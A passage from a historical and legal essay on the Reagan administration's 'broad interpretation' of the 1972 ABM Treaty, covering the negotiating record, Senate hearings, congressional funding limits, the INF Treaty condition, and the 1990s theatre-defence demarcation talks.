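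Agreed Statement D is a much bigger problem for Sofaer's definition. It uses the phrases "ABM systems based on other physical principles" and "components capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers and radars. On his reading of Article II, a device with none of the 1972 components is not an ABM system, so the first phrase would contradict itself. The parties plainly thought that a laser weapon could be an ABM system. The statement also aims to uphold Article III's limits on deployment, which makes sense only if that article already covers future systems. Article V uses the same term, which suggests that it covers them too.

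This objection defeats the textual argument as Sofaer made it. He would have to show that "ABM systems" includes lasers in Agreed Statement D and Article III but excludes them in Article V, and nothing in the wording indicates that the term changes meaning.

The redundancy argument is weaker than it first appears. The negotiators settled Agreed Statement D early in 1972, before they completed the wording of Article III in late April, so they were not adding the statement to a finished ban. The statement also adds a rough test for when a new device counts as a component, in the phrase "capable of substituting for", and sets out how the two countries could agree to permit one.

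The word "created" fits the narrow interpretation too. Article V bans mobile and space-based systems, but each country could still develop a fixed, land-based laser at a test range. Once either country had created one, the two governments would need a rule on deployment, which Agreed Statement D supplied. This also explains why the statement mentions only deployment, which was the only activity involving fixed lasers that the negotiators wanted to stop.

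Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters should give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's "object and purpose". An unlimited right to test lasers in orbit would undermine the ABM Treaty's protection against breakout, even if the ban on deployment remained.

Nitze saw another problem with reading sentences in isolation. Read alone, the exemption for space-tracking radars in Agreed Statement F would support the Soviet defence of the Krasnoyarsk radar. The American charge against the radar depended on reading the exemption together with the treaty's wider purpose, so the administration needed one method of interpretation to condemn the radar and a different one to allow its own lasers.

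### What did the Soviet negotiators accept?

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty's negotiating record supplements its text and can be used to confirm a meaning or settle one that remains unclear. Sofaer relied heavily on the ABM Treaty's record. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) reports that the administration at first kept the record from the Senate, which obtained it in 1986 after many months of pressure. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, then examined it for a series of studies he began publishing in March 1987.

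The negotiating record consists mostly of American cables and memoranda, so it gives an American view of what Soviet negotiators said. Much of what the public has seen comes from excerpts that Sofaer and Nunn selected. Even so, both camps accept that the most important exchanges took place, but they disagree about what the speakers meant.

On 17 August 1971 the American delegation proposed banning mobile and space-based interceptors, launchers, radars and "other devices to perform the functions of these components". Gerard Smith told the Soviet side that the agreement should cover "possible future types". A separate paragraph would have banned deploying such devices even at fixed sites. The Soviet negotiators resisted this paragraph for months.

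The Soviet negotiators accepted the ban on mobile systems much sooner. In September a working group under Sidney Graybeal and Viktor Karpov discussed what became Article V. Karpov proposed replacing the American list with the general phrase "ABM systems and their components". On 15 September he said this phrase "obviates the requirement" for the words "other devices". Graybeal asked whether it would cover "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed it would. On 24 September the American delegation reported to Washington that the two sides had provisionally agreed on a ban that included future components.

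McConnell's summary presents the deletion of "other devices" as evidence that the Soviet delegation refused to limit future technology. A deletion on its own often does suggest that, but Karpov said these words were deleted because the general phrase already covered what they had covered.

Sofaer answered that Karpov might have meant future versions of familiar components, such as faster interceptors or more powerful radars. Nitze took the same view when he debated the record with John Rhinelander, the American delegation's former legal adviser, in early 1987. According to the State Department record of their conversation, Nitze accepted that Karpov had said Article V covered future systems, but called the remark ambiguous. Nitze's reading hardly fits Karpov's exchange with Graybeal, although the word "future" alone allows it. Karpov and Graybeal were discussing whether they still needed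 a phrase about devices *other than* interceptors, launchers and radars. That phrase would never have been needed to cover a faster interceptor, which is still an interceptor.

The negotiators next discussed the definition in Article II. Oleg Grinevsky, Raymond Garthoff's Soviet counterpart, wanted to introduce the list of components with "namely" or "consisting of". Garthoff reminded him that both sides expected future systems, and added "currently". Grinevsky returned the next day, 21 December 1971, with his delegation's consent. He and a colleague described accepting the word as a concession that had caused "a very delicate situation" among the Soviet negotiators. Sofaer left that remark out of the excerpts he published, although it is good evidence that the Soviet negotiators knew "currently" made a difference.

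The best Soviet-side argument for the broad interpretation comes from the same meeting. According to McConnell's summary, the Soviet delegation accepted the phrase only after the Americans explicitly assured them that any limits on future systems would be set outside Article II. Garthoff did say something similar, that Article II contained definitions, not obligations, and that any ban on all deployment of future systems would have to come from another provision. But those limits could have been in Article V, which the working group had provisionally agreed on three months before, and not only in Agreed Statement D.

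Later Soviet remarks fit the narrow interpretation better. While resisting a ban on deploying future systems at fixed sites, Vadim Chulitsky argued that the ban on air-based and space-based systems was already "adequate to cover the problem of future systems". He said he meant "unknown systems", which is hard to reconcile with Sofaer's suggestion that he meant improved missiles and radars. Chulitsky cited Article V's coverage of future technology to argue against further limits, so if he thought the article covered only missiles, he had no reason to exaggerate its coverage. In April 1972 Grinevsky said that the general ban in Article III "would ban 'other systems'".

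Sofaer eventually conceded much of this. In his 1987 analysis he wrote that the parties believed Articles I, II and III together expressed their intention to bar deployment of all devices based on other physical principles. If Article II's definition includes such devices for that purpose, he needed to explain why the same definition excludes them in Article V. He could still argue that the Soviet Union had agreed to ban only deployment, but that argument depends on a reading of Karpov's remark that its context makes unlikely.

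The people closest to the record mostly rejected Sofaer's conclusion. Eight American negotiators, including Smith, Garthoff and Rhinelander, wrote in a joint letter that their Soviet counterparts had shared their view of Article V. They were defending their own work and a treaty they valued. William Sims, the lawyer who compiled and analysed the record for Sofaer, had less personal stake, and he found the record "compelling in its support of the narrow interpretation". Nitze was the exception among the senior negotiators, but he had upheld the narrow interpretation in letters in 1977 and in a speech as late as May 1985.

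### The doubt that remains about 1971

Nitze told Rhinelander that he had reviewed the record carefully and found nothing that made clear the Soviet Union had agreed to confine new technologies to fixed sites. That is a high standard of proof, but the published exchanges do not meet it, because no Soviet negotiator says in them that the treaty would ban testing a laser in space.

American secrecy may help to explain the vague wording. The delegation had orders in 1971 not to discuss which new technologies might be useful, because the United States was secretly working on ground-based lasers. Sofaer replied, according to Holmes and Weinrod, that the record contains too many American references to lasers for secrecy to be the explanation. But in the State Department record, Nitze recalled that Garthoff received permission to mention lasers only after a long discussion of new principles without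 examples. The Soviet delegation may therefore have heard a good deal about lasers before the treaty was signed, yet still have agreed to Article V in September 1971 without hearing what the "future components" might be.

Rhinelander's own papers raise some further doubt. Holmes and Weinrod cite a 1972 memorandum in which he raised concerns about imprecise wording. Defenders of the narrow interpretation say his concerns were about smaller matters, such as devices that only assisted a component, and that the Americans resolved them with the Soviet side. But Rhinelander told Nitze that in about April 1972 the delegation "decided not to go back to the question of Article V and future components". The delegates may have thought the question closed, as he said, but they may also have preferred not to risk an unwelcome answer. His recollection was fifteen years old and unreliable on dates, since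 he placed the agreement on "currently" in late 1970, a year too early.

These gaps make it reasonable to ask how fully the Soviet delegation understood what it had accepted. But they do not show that the delegation rejected the American position, and Sofaer needed to show that to override the treaty's text.

### What the two governments said from 1972 to 1985

If both parties to a treaty apply it the same way for years, their practice is evidence of what it means. The Vienna Convention gives that evidence more weight than the negotiating record. But Sofaer didn't finish his study of the parties' practice until 1987, long after McFarlane's announcement.

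Before the 1985 announcement, American official statements supported the narrow interpretation. The annual statements that presidents sent to Congress for fiscal years 1979 to 1985 applied the ban on developing and testing space-based systems to every technology. The one for 1985 specifically included directed-energy weapons, which include lasers and particle beams. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported in the week of the announcement that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had opposed testing of new ABM technology since the treaty began, but this is too broad, because the treaty allowed tests of fixed, land-based lasers. Nitze confirmed privately that Congress and the allies had heard the narrow interpretation until the day before he wrote. Sofaer acknowledged that American statements to the Soviet Union from 1973 to 1985 appeared consistent with it.

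Sofaer did dispute the Soviet half, claiming that Moscow began advancing the narrow interpretation only after October 1985. Several statements show that this is wrong. The clearest is an article in *Pravda* on 4 June 1985 by Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff. He attacked the view that the treaty permitted the development of "exotic" defences such as lasers. He argued that Article II covered any system intended to counter strategic missiles, and that Article V banned creating or testing such systems in space. This was the full narrow interpretation, published four months before McFarlane's broadcast. Sofaer's study of later practice did not mention the article.

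Akhromeyev had an obvious motive for endorsing the narrow interpretation, since it would restrain SDI, by then the main Soviet worry in arms control. So did General Nikolai Chervov, who said in April 1983, a few weeks after Reagan's speech launching the programme, that Article V applied to lasers and beam weapons. Their motive makes these statements weaker evidence of what Soviet negotiators believed in 1971, but it matters much less for the legal question, because the United States held the same view at the time. By June 1985 both governments had publicly adopted the narrow interpretation, so neither could later complain that the other had never accepted it.

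Defenders of the broad interpretation disagreed about Soviet behaviour. McConnell's summary dates the Soviet campaign for the narrow interpretation to March 1985, which contradicts Sofaer's claim that the campaign followed the American announcement. The summary also asserts that the Soviet Union had always considered such testing legal for itself, but it cites no Soviet statement saying so. Sofaer's supporters did have a statement from 1972, when Andrei Grechko, the Soviet defence minister, told Soviet legislators that the treaty placed no limits on "research and experimental work" to defend the country against nuclear missiles. His words could cover tests of lasers in space, but they could equally refer to laboratory research and ground tests, which everyone agreed were legal, and he did not mention new technologies.

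One exchange avoids the problem of motive because it predates SDI. In 1976, when the two countries were negotiating a limit on missiles with several warheads, the American negotiator Ralph Earle proposed using the word "currently" in the new text, as in Article II of the ABM Treaty. Karpov, by then head of the Soviet delegation, answered that the word had suited the ABM Treaty "because of the unlimited duration". He evidently understood that it kept the definition open to later technology. Nunn concluded that this exchange and a Soviet complaint about SDI in the Standing Consultative Commission in early 1985 "unequivocally underscore" the narrow interpretation. That is a little strong for the 1976 remark, which concerned a different treaty and did not mention Article V, but the remark supports Garthoff's account of why he chose the word.

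Neither country tested a missile-defence laser in space during these years, and Sofaer agreed that there was no evidence of a Soviet test. This proves little by itself, because lasers powerful enough for a weapon were too large to put in orbit in the early 1970s, so both governments would have refrained from such tests even if they had thought them legal. Their statements are better evidence of how they interpreted the treaty.

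### What did the Senate hear in 1972?

Nixon's officials explained the treaty to the Senate before it voted, and their explanations are among the clearest evidence of what the American government thought it had signed. Asked whether the treaty would stop the development of space-based lasers that attacked missiles soon after launch, Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, replied in writing that it prohibited the development and testing of space-based systems but placed no such restrictions on lasers for "fixed, land-based ABM systems". His answer matches the narrow interpretation's result for the same laser in the worked example.

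Other witnesses gave the same account. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, told Senator Henry Jackson that each country could develop and test future systems if they were fixed and land-based. General Bruce Palmer, the acting Army chief of staff, said that the military chiefs knew of this condition and had agreed to it. Senator James Buckley also understood the treaty this way. He was one of two senators to vote against it, and he opposed it partly because Article V would ban testing a laser in space.

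Holmes and Weinrod, like McConnell, relied on two other witnesses, Secretary of State William Rogers and Smith. Rogers had written that the treaty would not permit the "deployment" of a system without interceptors, launchers and radars. Smith told senators that systems based on different principles could be deployed only if the two countries amended the treaty. Neither said explicitly that the treaty confined development and testing to fixed, land-based systems. But both were describing the rule on deployment, and doing so did not deny a separate rule on development and testing. The explanation that Rogers sent with the treaty also stated that Article II defines an ABM system "in terms of its function", which is the point Sofaer had to deny.

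Sofaer first claimed that these hearings gave fairly consistent support to the broad interpretation. After critics pointed to statements he had omitted, including Laird's, he withdrew the claim and blamed young lawyers on his staff. He then called the hearings inconsistent and argued that most explanations given at such hearings did not bind a president anyway. In 1988 he called the criticism of his work "very unfair and unjustified", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top State Department Lawyer Bitter About Criticism Over ABM Treaty*.

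Nunn's first study covered the hearings. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reported that he rejected the claim that the treaty's wording was ambiguous, but acknowledged that the negotiations or later practice might still support the administration. He then studied both and decided that neither did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans* called him a conservative and the Senate's leading expert on defence, so his conclusion was hard to dismiss as hostility to weapons programmes. Nixon himself said in 1988 that the Senate had received the narrow interpretation and that there was "no question about that".

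The Reagan administration's one remaining serious answer, as Harbour describes it, was that the treaty the Senate approved was not the one the negotiators had made with Moscow, and that only the negotiated treaty was binding. This is logically possible, because an American official cannot create a Soviet obligation by describing it to American senators. The hearings therefore show what the Nixon administration believed, and they matter a great deal for the president's duties under American law, but they cannot settle what the Soviet Union had accepted.

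That answer makes the case for the broad interpretation depend entirely on the negotiations of 1971 and 1972. The interpretation holds only if Karpov's "future components" meant just better missiles and radars, and if later Soviet statements do not count. The second condition is harder to meet. Even if the Soviet negotiators were unsure in 1971 what they were accepting, their government had clearly adopted the narrow interpretation by June 1985, while the American government still held it.

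Sofaer may have been answering a different question from his critics. He told reporters in May 1987 that his job as a lawyer was to inform Reagan about "the scope of his discretion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. A lawyer looking for the limit of what a client can claim needs only an arguable reading, whereas Nunn and the former negotiators wanted the best one. But the administration told the public that the broad interpretation was "fully justified", which is a much stronger claim than calling it arguable.

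Choosing the narrow interpretation did not settle every dispute about new technology. Nitze and Rhinelander disagreed about what the Soviet negotiators had accepted, but in early 1987 they agreed that the more important question was what counted as a component. Rhinelander gave the example of the Airborne Optical Adjunct, a telescope on a Boeing 767, which he thought was close to being able to replace a radar.

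## What did the broad interpretation change in practice?

The United States maintained the broad interpretation from October 1985 until July 1993 but never openly ran a test that depended on it. Its main effects were political. It started a dispute with the Senate over who decides what a treaty means, and for almost four years it was an obstacle to a treaty on strategic weapons.

### A right the administration did not use

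On 11 October 1985, five days after Robert McFarlane announced the broad interpretation on television, Reagan met his senior advisers to decide how to handle it. *SDI and the ABM Treaty* (Irish, 1986) reports that Shultz hinted he might resign, and that the argument ended in a compromise, which Shultz announced three days later. The administration would claim the broad interpretation but keep its tests within the narrow one.

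Richard Perle, whose Pentagon office had originated the new interpretation, called this restraint temporary. According to Irish, the administration wrote in its arms control impact statement for 1986 that it would turn to the broad interpretation if Congress did not approve the funds requested for SDI. Perle also accepted that the Soviet Union was now within its rights to test exotic weapons, so the United States was observing a limit that it had in effect told its rival did not exist.

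Irish expected no SDI project to leave the research stage until the early 1990s, so the Pentagon was claiming a right it would not use for years. He concluded that it pushed the claim in autumn 1985 to stop Reagan from reaffirming the narrow interpretation at Geneva that November, when he would meet Mikhail Gorbachev for the first time. Just before the summit, the press obtained a letter in which Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, urged Reagan to reject any agreement that held SDI to the narrow interpretation. Irish's conclusion is an inference from one letter, but it fits the timing better than any testing schedule does.

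The State Department and the Pentagon described the compromise differently. The State Department called the broad interpretation "fully justified", which left room for the narrow one to be reasonable too. The Pentagon called the broad interpretation "the legally correct interpretation". According to Koplow (1989), in *Constitutional Bait and Switch*, the Pentagon shortened this to "LCI" and told the Soviet delegation in Geneva of its view. Nitze defended the State Department's wording by arguing that the United States should not be bound by an obligation that the Soviet Union did not accept. This reciprocity argument did not require him to say that the narrow interpretation misread the treaty.

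### Could one new part exempt a whole system?

Pressure to use the broad interpretation grew in early 1987, when the administration was considering early deployment of a partial missile defence. Its main weapons would be rockets in orbit that homed in on Soviet missiles and destroyed them by collision. The Pentagon wanted to test one against a target launched from Earth on Delta 181, a space experiment planned for early 1988 that was supposed to carry only sensors.

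The broad interpretation did not clearly allow this test. It exempted lasers and other devices based on new physical principles, but a rocket that hits a missile looks like an "ABM interceptor missile", which Article II names. If it is one, Article V bans testing it from orbit under either interpretation. Nitze supported the broad interpretation, but in a memorandum to Shultz that March he worked through the argument the Pentagon would need and found problems at nearly every step.

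The Pentagon argued that the rocket used "other physical principles" because it would find its target with infrared and ultraviolet sensors instead of radar. Nitze thought this reasonable in itself. But the United States was already working on an infrared-guided interceptor when it signed the treaty in 1972, and nobody claimed then that the treaty did not cover it. Nobody now claimed an exemption for the ground-launched infrared-guided interceptors that SDI was developing, either. Such a claim would have contradicted defence officials, who had told Congress that they could legally deploy 100 of these interceptors at Grand Forks. If infrared guidance made an interceptor exotic, Agreed Statement D would have banned deploying them even there.

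If the guidance did turn the rocket into something other than an ABM interceptor, the rocket would come under Article VI, which forbade testing non-ABM missiles in an ABM mode. Supporters of the test replied that the negotiators had meant Article VI for anti-aircraft missiles, but Nitze pointed out that its wording was broad. The launcher in orbit also needed an exemption, and the argument for one was that it carried a new type of sensor. Nitze said the sensor was there only for convenience.

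Some officials proposed an interpretation that Nitze described as broader than the broad one. They argued that if any component of a system was based on other physical principles, every component was exempt from the treaty's main articles. In reply, Nitze imagined the Soviet Union giving the Galosh interceptors around Moscow a new homing device and then claiming that only Agreed Statement D still applied to the whole Galosh system. He wrote that common sense suggested the United States would not accept this. By the same logic, the Soviet Union could have tested ordinary ABM launchers and radars on trucks anywhere in the country, so long as they belonged to a system with one new part.

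| Test in orbit | Narrow interpretation | Broad interpretation | "Broader than broad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laser that can destroy missiles | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| An interceptor rocket guided by infrared sensors | Banned | Banned, unless its guidance makes it exotic | Allowed |
| An interceptor rocket guided by radar, in a system that also has a laser | Banned | Banned | Allowed |

The broad interpretation gave SDI the most freedom with lasers and particle beams, which were far from ready, and the least with the rockets its officials wanted to test soon. Officials who needed a legal basis for the rockets had to argue for more than the administration had claimed in 1985.

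Nitze also had trouble finding out what else the Pentagon wanted to test. In March 1987 he asked the SDI Organization which tests ruled out by the narrow interpretation it would recommend under the broad one, and why the broad one would permit them. According to a State Department editorial note, he complained to Shultz that the organisation had refused to discuss the details with him or his staff. The organisation's director, General James Abrahamson, had just visited the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and Nitze could not answer Shultz's questions about what Abrahamson had reportedly told her.

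Independent scientists doubted that SDI needed to exceed the limits of the narrow interpretation. The physicist Sidney Drell told Nitze that neither interpretation would obstruct the necessary work for about a decade. An interceptor's guidance package then weighed about 20 pounds, he said, which brought the whole interceptor to 250 to 500 pounds. Engineers had to reduce the package to about 2 pounds, and most of that work belonged in the laboratory. Drell thought earlier tests in space were meant to impress people in the Pentagon and Congress.

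Nitze's contacts in the SDI programme had told him the opposite, that the research could not advance without realistic tests against a target in space. But Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who studied the testing plans under contract to the administration, agreed with Drell. He found that SDI could address all the outstanding scientific and technological questions about feasibility within the narrow interpretation. Full-scale tests might still have helped engineers build a working weapon sooner, but they were not yet needed to learn whether one was possible.

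### Congress restricts the money

Senator Sam Nunn warned Reagan of "a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions" after reports of the new testing plans. When he had finished his studies of the treaty, he and Senator Carl Levin, another Democrat, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have barred SDI tests that went beyond the narrow interpretation. Republicans delayed it with a long filibuster, and the two sides reached a compromise late in 1987.

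The compromise, section 225 of the defence authorisation act for 1988 and 1989, avoided the legal question. Koplow explains that the law allowed the Pentagon to spend money only on tests that the administration had already described publicly. Everyone agreed that those tests were consistent with the narrow interpretation, but the law did not require SDI to follow that interpretation, so Reagan could accept the limit without giving up his legal claim. The Pentagon would have to ask Congress before adding an interceptor to a sensor experiment.

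The restriction had two weaknesses. Congress had to renew it, which it did in the following years with much less controversy. It also relied on the Pentagon's own descriptions of its tests. But it applied regardless of what Soviet negotiators had meant in 1971, and a president could not get around it with a new legal opinion.

### Can a president depart from what the Senate was told?

The Reagan administration's defence of the broad interpretation led to a larger constitutional dispute. Nixon's officials had described the narrow interpretation to the Senate in 1972. If what they told the Senate bound later presidents, Reagan could not adopt the broad interpretation on his own, whatever the negotiating record showed.

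In March 1987 Sofaer told a joint hearing of two Senate committees that the Senate consents to the treaty as made, "irrespective of the explanations" it receives. Senator Joseph Biden, who was chairing, asked him to repeat this and called it "absolutely staggering". Sofaer later said he had meant only that explanations to the Senate did not bind the Soviet Union. But in May he set out a fuller position on the president's duties at home, which became known as the Sofaer doctrine. Under this doctrine, an official's explanation bound a later president only if the Senate had generally understood it, clearly intended it to be binding, and relied on it when consenting to the treaty.

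One argument for the president's freedom to interpret a treaty is that senators vote on its text and any conditions they attach, not on the testimony. If a point matters to them, they can write it into a condition. Robert Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, went further than Sofaer, arguing that the Senate's views had no legal force unless it expressed them formally when it consented. Another argument is that presidents conduct foreign policy and have to interpret treaties as circumstances change. Koplow rejected the Sofaer doctrine but accepted that presidents deserve substantial deference.

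The president's side also argued that it would be unfair to hold a president to explanations given only to American senators, because he might be observing limits that Moscow had never accepted. Congress had already seen how little an American explanation could bind the Soviet Union under the 1972 interim agreement on offensive weapons. Soviet negotiators refused to define a "heavy" missile, so the United States issued its own definition, which Henry Kissinger described as a "safeguard". The Soviet Union then tested a larger missile, the SS-19, that was inconsistent with the American definition, and the United States had to acknowledge that this was not a violation.

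The Senate's case rested on its constitutional power to approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. That power would mean little if a president could win its consent to one treaty and later carry out another. Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of American foreign relations law, told the senators that a president can make a treaty only as the Senate understood it. The three tests of the Sofaer doctrine were also almost impossible to pass, because nobody could prove that the whole Senate had relied on one explanation of one clause.

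Nunn also objected to the doctrine on practical grounds. A cautious Senate would have to turn every important answer from a witness into a formal condition, perhaps hundreds in all, and he said treaties burdened in this way "would sink under their own weight". Senators would also have to read the whole secret negotiating record to check that officials had described it accurately.

The two sides were partly talking about different obligations. American law can hold the president to a stricter interpretation of a treaty than the one that binds the United States to the other country, a possibility Koplow accepted. He thought that once the president and the Senate have jointly settled an interpretation, neither can change it alone. But he did not treat every remark at a hearing as a settlement, and he would also look at the text, later practice, the other country's attitude and the size of the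 change.

By these standards, the Senate had a strong case on the ABM Treaty, because several senior officials had given the same answer to direct questions about lasers. It would have a much weaker case on a point that one witness had mentioned once. There was almost no court precedent, so the outcome depended mainly on what the Senate could get from a president who needed its votes.

### The condition on the INF Treaty

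The Senate got that opportunity with the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev had signed in December 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles. Leading Democrats wanted an assurance that no president would reinterpret it. In February 1988 Shultz promised that the Reagan administration would not depart from what its witnesses said. He called their testimony "authoritative" but would not call it binding on future presidents. In March Arthur Culvahouse, the White House counsel, repeated the tests of the Sofaer doctrine in two letters to the Senate.

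On 26 May 1988 the Senate voted 72 to 27 to attach a condition, first proposed by Biden, to its approval of the INF Treaty. The condition required the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time of consent, based on the treaty's text and officials' authoritative explanations to the Senate. A president could adopt a different interpretation only if the Senate consented to a new treaty or protocol, or if Congress passed an act. The next day the Senate voted 67 to 30 to reject an amendment from the Republican Arlen Specter that would have written the administration's tests into the approval. It then approved the treaty by 93 to 5.

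Reagan completed ratification of the INF Treaty in Moscow on 1 June. Nine days later he wrote to the Senate that he could not accept any reduction in the president's constitutional powers, and that the Senate alone could not change the principles courts use to interpret treaties. Senator Robert Byrd, the majority leader, replied that Reagan had accepted the condition by exchanging the instruments of ratification. Nunn said the condition was now law and a president could not alter it by letter. This was a strong argument as applied to the INF Treaty, because Reagan had taken the Senate's consent with the condition attached.

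The votes had less effect on the ABM Treaty because the condition applied only to the INF Treaty. Its supporters said that it restated a constitutional rule for all treaties, and the size of the majority showed that the Senate had rejected Sofaer's view. But the administration never withdrew that view, and Koplow described the result as an impasse that would last until the next controversy. The restriction on test funding remained the only firm legal barrier to using the broad interpretation.

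### Allies and the strategic arms talks

Thatcher and Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, generally supported Reagan but also strongly criticised the broad interpretation, although Koplow notes that some allied governments later supported it. Allied governments had reason to worry that the United States was changing an agreement affecting their security without consulting them. The Soviet reaction was harsher, with Marshal Akhromeyev calling the new interpretation "deliberate deceit" in *Pravda* two weeks after the announcement.

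The main diplomatic damage was in the Defense and Space Talks, the US-Soviet negotiations on missile defence that had opened in Geneva in the spring of 1985. The United States at first held to the narrow interpretation, but after October it insisted on the broad one for the rest of Reagan's presidency. The Soviet Union refused to conclude a strategic arms treaty unless both countries kept to the narrow interpretation. The United States, in turn, made its offers on missile defence depend on Soviet agreement to cut offensive weapons.

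Both the broad interpretation and Soviet demands for limits on space testing contributed to the deadlock. According to the State Department's note, Henry Cooper, an American negotiator, said in March 1987 that Moscow would permit laboratory research on components based on new principles but wanted to ban all testing of such components, and even of their "elements", in space. This went beyond the narrow interpretation, which allowed experiments in orbit with devices that could not replace an ABM component. Even if the Reagan administration had dropped the broad interpretation, the two sides would have had to argue about how to distinguish an element from a component.

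American officials also disagreed among themselves about what they were offering. They had discussed a period of about ten years in which neither country would deploy new defences. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, believed that the ABM Treaty would then expire, so the United States could deploy defences without giving notice of withdrawal. Nitze thought that both countries would return to the treaty with all its limits intact. This disagreement made it hard for Soviet negotiators to value a promise to keep the treaty for ten years.

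In September 1989, the month it agreed to demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet Union stopped demanding an agreed interpretation before it would sign START, the strategic arms treaty. It warned instead that it would treat American tests beyond what the narrow interpretation allowed as grounds for leaving START. The change removed an obstacle that had lasted nearly four years, without requiring the United States to admit anything. A president who tested a laser in orbit would now risk losing the cuts in Soviet missiles.

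George H. W. Bush could have ended the dispute when he became president in 1989. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had called the unilateral reinterpretation "unbefitting the United States" and recommended returning to the narrow interpretation. But Vice President Dan Quayle and Defence Secretary Dick Cheney had strongly supported the broad one. After months of review, the Bush administration kept the broad interpretation and left the American position in the Defense and Space Talks unchanged.

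### The return to the narrow interpretation in 1993

The Clinton administration abandoned the broad interpretation in a letter of 13 July 1993 from Thomas Graham, acting director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to Senator Claiborne Pell. *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation* (Malamud, 1993) quotes Graham's statement that the administration would follow the "narrow" or "traditional" reading. *Clinton Kills Star Wars, Strictly Interprets Treaty* (Roanoke Times, 1993) described this as reversing an eight-year-old Republican policy. A later presidential directive, *PDD 17*, confirmed the narrow reading as American policy. According to the Heritage Foundation, the administration also discontinued the Defense and Space Talks in 1993.

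The reinterpretation failed as a way to get weapons tested. It was more effective as a way to avoid a commitment, since no administration reaffirmed the narrow interpretation for almost eight years and Reagan never traded limits on SDI for a strategic arms treaty. Whether that was a success depends on how valuable it was to keep SDI unrestricted in those years, when Drell and Carter judged that the narrow interpretation was not holding back the important research.

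The lack of tests does not prove that the legal and political checks would have stopped a determined president. Lasers powerful enough to raise the legal question were not ready for orbit, and the Pentagon could run many other experiments by defining them as something less than tests of ABM components. The interceptor proposed for Delta 181 is the best evidence that the checks mattered, because the Pentagon wanted that test in 1987. Nitze's objections and the unresolved doubts of government lawyers were the first obstacles, and by the end of the year Congress had restricted the money.

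The restraint also made the claim easier to reverse. By 1993 the United States had not publicly acknowledged any test results that depended on the broad interpretation, so Clinton could give it up by letter. If the Pentagon had spent those years testing lasers in orbit, a letter could have stopped further tests, but American engineers would have kept what they had learned.

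## Could the treaty be adapted by agreement in the 1990s?

The Clinton administration gave up the broad interpretation of the ABM Treaty in July 1993 but still wanted missile defences that the treaty might restrict, so it tried to change the rules with Russia's consent. By September 1997 the two governments had agreed on a clearer line between permitted and forbidden systems, but the United States never ratified the agreement. The United States later tried to amend the treaty to allow a national missile defence, but Russia refused.

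### How shorter-range missiles blurred the line

The ABM Treaty limited only defences against "strategic" ballistic missiles. Each country could build defences against shorter-range, or theatre, missiles if it kept to Article VI and gave those defences no capability against strategic missiles. The treaty did not define a strategic missile.

The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, last updated in April 2000, explains what the negotiators meant by "strategic". They relied on the interim agreement on offensive weapons, which the two countries signed on the same day as the treaty. That agreement treated land-based missiles as strategic if they could fly 5,500 kilometres, roughly the distance between the two countries. Submarines could sail closer to their targets, so the agreement also covered some that carried the Soviet SS-N-5,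 which had a range of only 1,400 kilometres. By that precedent, any missile that flew farther than 1,400 kilometres might count as strategic.

This standard had become awkward by the 1990s. The superpowers had retired their older, short-range submarine missiles, while China had built the CSS-2, a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. Iraq's Scud attacks in the 1991 Gulf War had increased American interest in theatre defences. A defence against the CSS-2 could be of little use against a modern ICBM and still break the standard, which was derived from an obsolete Soviet missile.

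Speed separates the two kinds of missile better than range does. The CSS-2 reportedly reaches about 5 kilometres per second, and modern strategic missiles at least 7. But an interceptor that can hit the slower missile does not become useless against the faster one. Suppose a defence can engage a warhead over the last 500 kilometres of its flight:

At 5 km/s: 500 km ÷ 5 km/s = 100 seconds

At 7 km/s: 500 km ÷ 7 km/s ≈ 71 seconds

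The defence loses more than a quarter of its time but might still intercept the missile, so any numerical limit would allow some capability against strategic missiles.

### Negotiating a new line

The idea of changing the treaty by agreement predated Clinton's presidency. In October 1991 Gorbachev said he would consider American proposals for non-nuclear missile defences. In *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles*, the Heritage Foundation analyst Spring (1991) urged President Bush to ask for eight sites of 100 interceptors each, up to 1,000 interceptors in space, and an expiry date for the treaty at the end of 1999.

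In June 1992 Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed to develop a jointly controlled defence. *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* (Savelyev, 1992) reports that a senior Russian diplomat, Grigory Berdennikov, argued that the treaty did not prevent this because it restricted only national defences. Savelyev, who wanted to scrap the treaty, called this argument dishonest and pointed out that Article IX forbade transferring ABM systems to other countries. He also expected amendment talks to drag on for years over which devices in space counted as weapons. These plans led to no amendment.

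The Clinton administration began with a narrower request. In late 1993 it proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM interceptor only if tests had shown that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. Russia feared that the United States would use theatre defences against Russian missiles whatever the tests had shown. It wanted to set the target speed at 3 kilometres per second, limit the interceptor's own speed to the same figure, and restrict how many theatre defences each country deployed and where.

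Each side's numbers suited its view of particular American weapons. The Army's THAAD (Theater High Altitude Area Defense) interceptor had a speed of about 2.8 kilometres per second, so the Russian speed limit would have allowed it. The limit would have banned the interceptors the Navy was considering, which flew at 4 to 4.8 kilometres per second. In January 1995, twenty-two Republican senators asked Clinton to suspend the talks, warning that further performance limits would turn the ABM Treaty into an "ABM/TMD treaty", one that also restricted theatre missile defence.

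Clinton and Yeltsin broke the deadlock at Helsinki in March 1997. The United States remained free to build faster interceptors and space-based sensors for theatre defence, and Russia obtained a ban on space-based theatre interceptors. Representatives of the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the resulting agreements in New York on 26 September.

### What the 1997 agreements allowed

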